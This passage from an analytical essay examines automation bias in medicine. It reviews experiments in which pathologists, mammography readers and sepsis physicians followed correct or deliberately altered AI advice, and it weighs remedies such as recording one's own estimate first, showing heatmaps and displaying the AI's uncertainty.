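All these experiments created time pressure with a clock instead of a backlog of cases. Rosbach and colleagues give this as a possible reason why negative consultations did not become more frequent in their experiment. A countdown allows the same few seconds for every image, easy or hard. A pathologist with 40 samples to finish by the evening can spend less time on the easy ones and more on the rest, so the same average time per case may impair their judgement less.

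A ten-second timer doesn't reproduce some effects of a heavy workload, such as tiredness that builds over a day and interruptions that divide attention. Most research on automation bias links it to doing several tasks at once, although Rosbach and colleagues note that it also occurs in single tasks, perhaps because some AI output is hard to verify. They add that a pathologist's daily stress also depends on things like sleep and relations with colleagues, and that tumour cell estimates lack the immediate life-or-death consequences of decisions in some other specialties.

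Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting results on how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied on it more when time was short, and Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. The difference may depend on the task. If a person can judge a case faster than she can read and interpret an AI's output, she may ignore the output when she is rushed. The pathologists had a single percentage next to the image, which takes almost no time to read, but checking the coloured dots it is based on takes much longer. With a display like that, hurried people could use the number without checking it.

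A hospital laboratory could measure the effect of workload more directly by randomly assigning the same pathologists to read 20 samples an hour on some days and 40 on others. If the laboratory also randomised the AI predictions they saw, noisier judgments on the busy days would make the measured weight on those predictions less precise but wouldn't inflate it.

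## Experience, confidence and the way the prediction is shown

A clinician's experience and the design of the display may also affect how closely she follows an AI. In the pathologist experiment, Rosbach and colleagues looked for differences between people with a second regression, which predicts the normalised reliance index:

index = 0.51 − 0.06 × experience − 0.03 × confidence alone + 0.08 × confidence with the AI

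The regression codes experience from 0 (less than five years) to 3 (more than fifteen years). Participants rated their confidence after every estimate in both rounds, and the regression codes these ratings from 0 ("not at all confident") to 4 ("completely confident"). As in the first regression, each participant has their own baseline.

Suppose a pathologist's confidence is 2 when she works alone and 3 with the AI. The predicted index is 0.69 if she has less than five years' experience and 0.51 if she has more than fifteen.

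Experienced pathologists could have a lower index without resisting the AI, simply because their own estimates change less between sessions. Session noise raises the index, and in Kazdal and colleagues' study the board-certified pathologists gave the most consistent answers on rereading. Experienced participants may also be more accurate, in which case they should give the AI less weight. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience, so the estimate for beginners is especially uncertain.

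The effect of unaided confidence is uncertain too. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.00.

### Does confidence lead to reliance?

Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling more confident with AI support may increase dependence on it. But participants rated their confidence after they had seen the AI prediction and submitted their answer, so agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident.

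Suppose a pathologist's independent estimate was 20% and the AI prediction is 40%. Two weeks later she looks at the image afresh and settles on 38%. The AI prediction is close to her new estimate, so she feels sure of her answer, and her index is 18/20, or 0.9. If she had settled on 24% instead, the AI prediction would have been further from her estimate, so she would have felt less sure, and her index would have been 4/20, or 0.2. High confidence goes with a high index here even though she relied on her own judgment in both cases.

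The regression also holds the clinician's unaided confidence constant, so the coefficient of 0.08 mostly describes what happens when her confidence rises between the two rounds. An obvious reason for such a rise is that the AI agreed with her. Similarly, Schultze and colleagues' students became more confident when they received advice close to their own answers, although they rarely changed those answers.

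In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents read mammograms alone and then with an AI. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. To find out whether confidence causes reliance, researchers would have to raise the confidence of randomly chosen participants before showing them the prediction.

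### Experience in a 2023 mammography experiment

Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten categories were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

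The first two columns in the table come from the review *Augmentation or erosion*, and the last two are roughly calculated from them. The calculation assumes that a reader copies the AI's suggestion with probability p and otherwise judges alone with accuracy q. She is then correct with probability p + (1 − p)q when the suggestion is right and (1 − p)q when it is wrong, so the two probabilities differ by p.

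| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied rate of copying | Implied accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

On this calculation, very experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong because they copied suggestions less often and were more often right when they didn't copy. The calculation assumes that the mammograms with right and wrong suggestions were equally hard and that readers copied right and wrong suggestions equally often. Unaided readings of the same mammograms would test these assumptions.

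The inexperienced readers' heavy reliance may have been sensible. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%, so a reader who was right 49% of the time would have done better by copying them all. A very experienced reader was about as accurate as the supposed AI and had less to gain from following it.

### Before or after the clinician's own judgment

A clinician who sees the AI prediction from the start may never form an independent opinion. If she sees it only after making her own judgment, she can return to that judgment, but she may also stick to it when the AI is right.

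The 2026 study *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, used both orders. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms in three phases, at least a month apart. They worked alone in the first phase, with an AI in the second, and with the AI and heatmaps in the third. Without telling them, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's categories up or down by one. Each radiologist therefore read 60 altered cases in each phase with the AI, and the six together made 360 such readings per phase.

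AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that in the study's second phase, radiologists followed the altered category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making a decision, which the study calls automation bias. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first judgment for it in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), which the study calls anchoring.

The difference of about two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The two rates also measure different things. A radiologist who saw the altered category first might have chosen it without the AI, because readers often disagree by one category. When the AI came second, the rate counts only radiologists who abandoned a correct first judgment, but it is a share of all 180 readings, including those where the first judgment was wrong. If first judgments were right 86% of the time, as unaided readings were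 in the unaltered cases, radiologists abandoned about 39% of their correct judgments.

A fairer test would randomise the order and compare how often the final answer matches the altered category. But these results give little reason to think that judging first protects a radiologist from a plausible wrong suggestion.

The least experienced radiologists followed the altered category in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%) when it came first, compared with 18 of 60 (30.0%) for the most experienced. The difference is in the same direction as in the 2023 experiment, but each group had only two radiologists, so one unusually trusting radiologist could have produced it.

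### Heatmaps and other explanations

The heatmaps coloured the parts of the mammogram that had most influenced the network. With the heatmaps, the error rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI's prediction came first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second.

Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the heatmaps always came last. The effects were also smaller after adjustment. The raw counts correspond to odds ratios of 0.38 and 0.41, but the study's regression models gave 0.56 and 0.61. An odds ratio of 0.56 would reduce a rate of 36% to about 24%, not 18%.

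The altered categories may have been easier to catch than real mistakes. If the researchers changed only the category, the heatmap still came from the network's original analysis, and a radiologist could notice that the two didn't match. When a network makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake look well founded. In a later opinion piece, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing. His warning doesn't contradict the study's result, because the study didn't test the network's own mistakes.

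Other research on explanations is less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* mentions earlier studies in which explanations increased reliance on AI advice even when it was wrong. In a 2023 pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists followed correct and incorrect suggestions alike, whether they were given no explanation, a partial one or an extensive one.

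A useful explanation would make clinicians rely less on wrong advice without making them doubt correct advice. In Pesapane and colleagues' unaltered cases, diagnostic accuracy was 86.2% without the AI and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, so radiologists still benefited from correct categories. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the AI, so we can't tell whether the heatmaps reduced that benefit.

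### When the AI marks nothing

An AI can also mislead a clinician by showing no prediction. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The AI scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring at least 10. The researchers chose 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

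In the cases where the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from 10 of the 14 cancers to five or six. Random variation between reading sessions can't easily explain the fall, because the researchers sorted the cases by the AI's errors, not by the readers' first answers. But no group read the cases twice without the AI, so a general change between the two rounds could have contributed.

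When the AI raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with its help, compared with 21% alone. They may have become less willing to recall women for more tests, which would reduce both false alarms and detected cancers. The scores may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. The AI marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers then marked anything. A score of 35 may have seemed low to a reader who already suspected cancer, and so lowered her estimate.

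The eye-tracking results suggest that readers searched less thoroughly. In the cases with missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. In the false-alarm cases, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues found no such changes when the AI was right.

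These differences are small. In a 25-second reading, the first one amounts to about 11 fixations instead of 12, which seems too little to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found without the AI. They may have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them.

A clinic that measured only the weight on displayed numbers would overlook these omission errors.

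### Options to consider or avoid

Some AI systems recommend actions instead of estimating a quantity. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of presenting such advice with 228 critical care physicians. For each case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the physicians decided how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

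Each physician worked through four to six difficult cases based on real patients, one of them without the AI. Physicians randomly received one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
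|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but none of the three groups with the AI differed significantly from physicians without it. Physicians without the AI also did better than its recommendation, which makes the same result among physicians with the AI less impressive.

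A single weight fits these choices poorly because treatment has two parts. Suppose a physician would give more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, while the AI recommends no fluid and one vasopressor. She decides on up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor. Her weight on the AI's advice is then 0.5 for fluid and 1 for vasopressors. A compromise on treatment also lacks the advantage it has in numerical estimates, where errors partly cancel, because a patient might need either a lot of fluid or none.

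If the advice lists several options, the formula has no single value for A. A list of options to avoid is even harder to fit, because it gives the physician options to move away from but none to move toward.

Sivaraman and colleagues instead sorted choices into treatments the AI had mentioned, treatments one step away from those, and treatments further off. When the AI gave a single recommendation, physicians chose that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without the AI. This increase was not detectably larger when the advice was good. But the share of choices one step away rose from 25.5% without the AI to 38.8% with it when the advice was poor, and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good.

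The researchers conclude that physicians turned weak advice into better plans, perhaps because it made them reconsider the case. One physician wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." But the increase with poor advice could be due to chance (p = 0.09). With only six cases, the pattern may also depend on where the best treatments happened to lie.

Even when an AI gives a number, a clinician's own estimate may not show the AI's full influence. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents AI estimates of cancer risk, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases that residents had put in the correct category, their choice of next step followed the AI's wrong estimate. A researcher who looked only at the category would conclude that the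 residents had ignored the AI's estimate in these cases.

### What remedies do to good advice

Measures that stop clinicians from following wrong advice can also make them follow correct advice less often. Suppose training halves the rate at which the inexperienced readers in the 2023 experiment copied the AI, from 60% to 30%. By the earlier calculation, their accuracy would rise from 20% to 35% when the suggestion was wrong, but fall from 80% to 65% when it was right. Their overall accuracy across the 40 mammograms would fall from 62% to 56%, and the drop would be larger with an AI that made fewer mistakes. For the very experienced readers, halving the rate would make almost no difference to overall accuracy.

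**Recording one's own estimate first.** Pesapane recommends reading the image before opening the AI's output, which he calls the easiest protection against anchoring. The evidence that this works is weak. In his study, error rates were similar whether the image or the AI's output came first, and the GPs who had written down an estimate still gave the cancer calculator a mean weight of 0.54.

Recording an estimate first probably makes clinicians rely less on correct advice as well as on wrong advice. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies. They measured self-anchoring by comparing how often clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they changed it to the right one. In the study of MRI scans, the odds of keeping the wrong answer were about seven times the odds of correcting it,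 which undermined the AI's potential benefit.

If clinicians record their disagreements with the AI, as Pesapane also suggests, a department can find out where its system tends to fail.

Delaying the prediction until after the clinician's first judgment has the same drawback. Withholding it removes the right advice along with the wrong. For the readers in Taib and colleagues' study, this would have restored the sensitivity lost in the cases with missed cancers but also removed the improvement in the false-alarm cases.

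Withholding the AI's prediction in some cases could work better if a hospital knew when the AI was likely to help. Jessie Gommers, who led another eye-tracking study of mammogram readers, proposes this in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support in her team's study looked longer at the areas the AI marked and less at the rest of the breast. The group is also studying whether to show the AI's findings immediately or only on request.

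Showing an AI's uncertainty could help people rely less on its wrong advice without rejecting much more of its correct advice, if the stated uncertainty matches the AI's real errors. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, though, people who rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions also rejected more of its correct ones.

At RSNA's 2026 conference, researchers presented a mammography AI that estimates its own reliability. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, so 94.6% of the AI's negative results were correct. These figures measure the AI's accuracy and don't show whether radiologists who see the uncertainty follow fewer wrong predictions.

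An uncertainty label may not help when the AI marks nothing. Lowering the threshold for marking a region would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but it might slow readers, who took a median of 34 seconds when the AI marked four or more regions and 25 seconds when it marked none.

**Less directive advice.** Offering physicians several options did not reduce their reliance on wrong advice, although Sivaraman and colleagues expected it to leave more room for physicians' own reasoning. Physicians who saw options to consider chose the mentioned treatments more often, whether the advice was good or poor. When the AI listed a good treatment among those to avoid, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

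In the 2023 pilot study of explanations, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, some radiologists also watched a video about the limitations of medical AI, some about its strengths, and some about both. They followed both correct and incorrect suggestions whichever video they saw, so the warning about limitations did not detectably change their reliance on either.

A short video is a weak form of training, but longer courses may not prevent the problem either. Sivaraman and colleagues say that clinicians often use AI suboptimally, and cite as an example a 2026 randomised trial of automation bias among physicians trained in AI literacy. Pesapane and colleagues propose teaching with cases where the radiologist and the AI disagree. This would be more useful if the AI were right in some of the cases, because trainees who saw only its mistakes might learn to reject all its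 advice.
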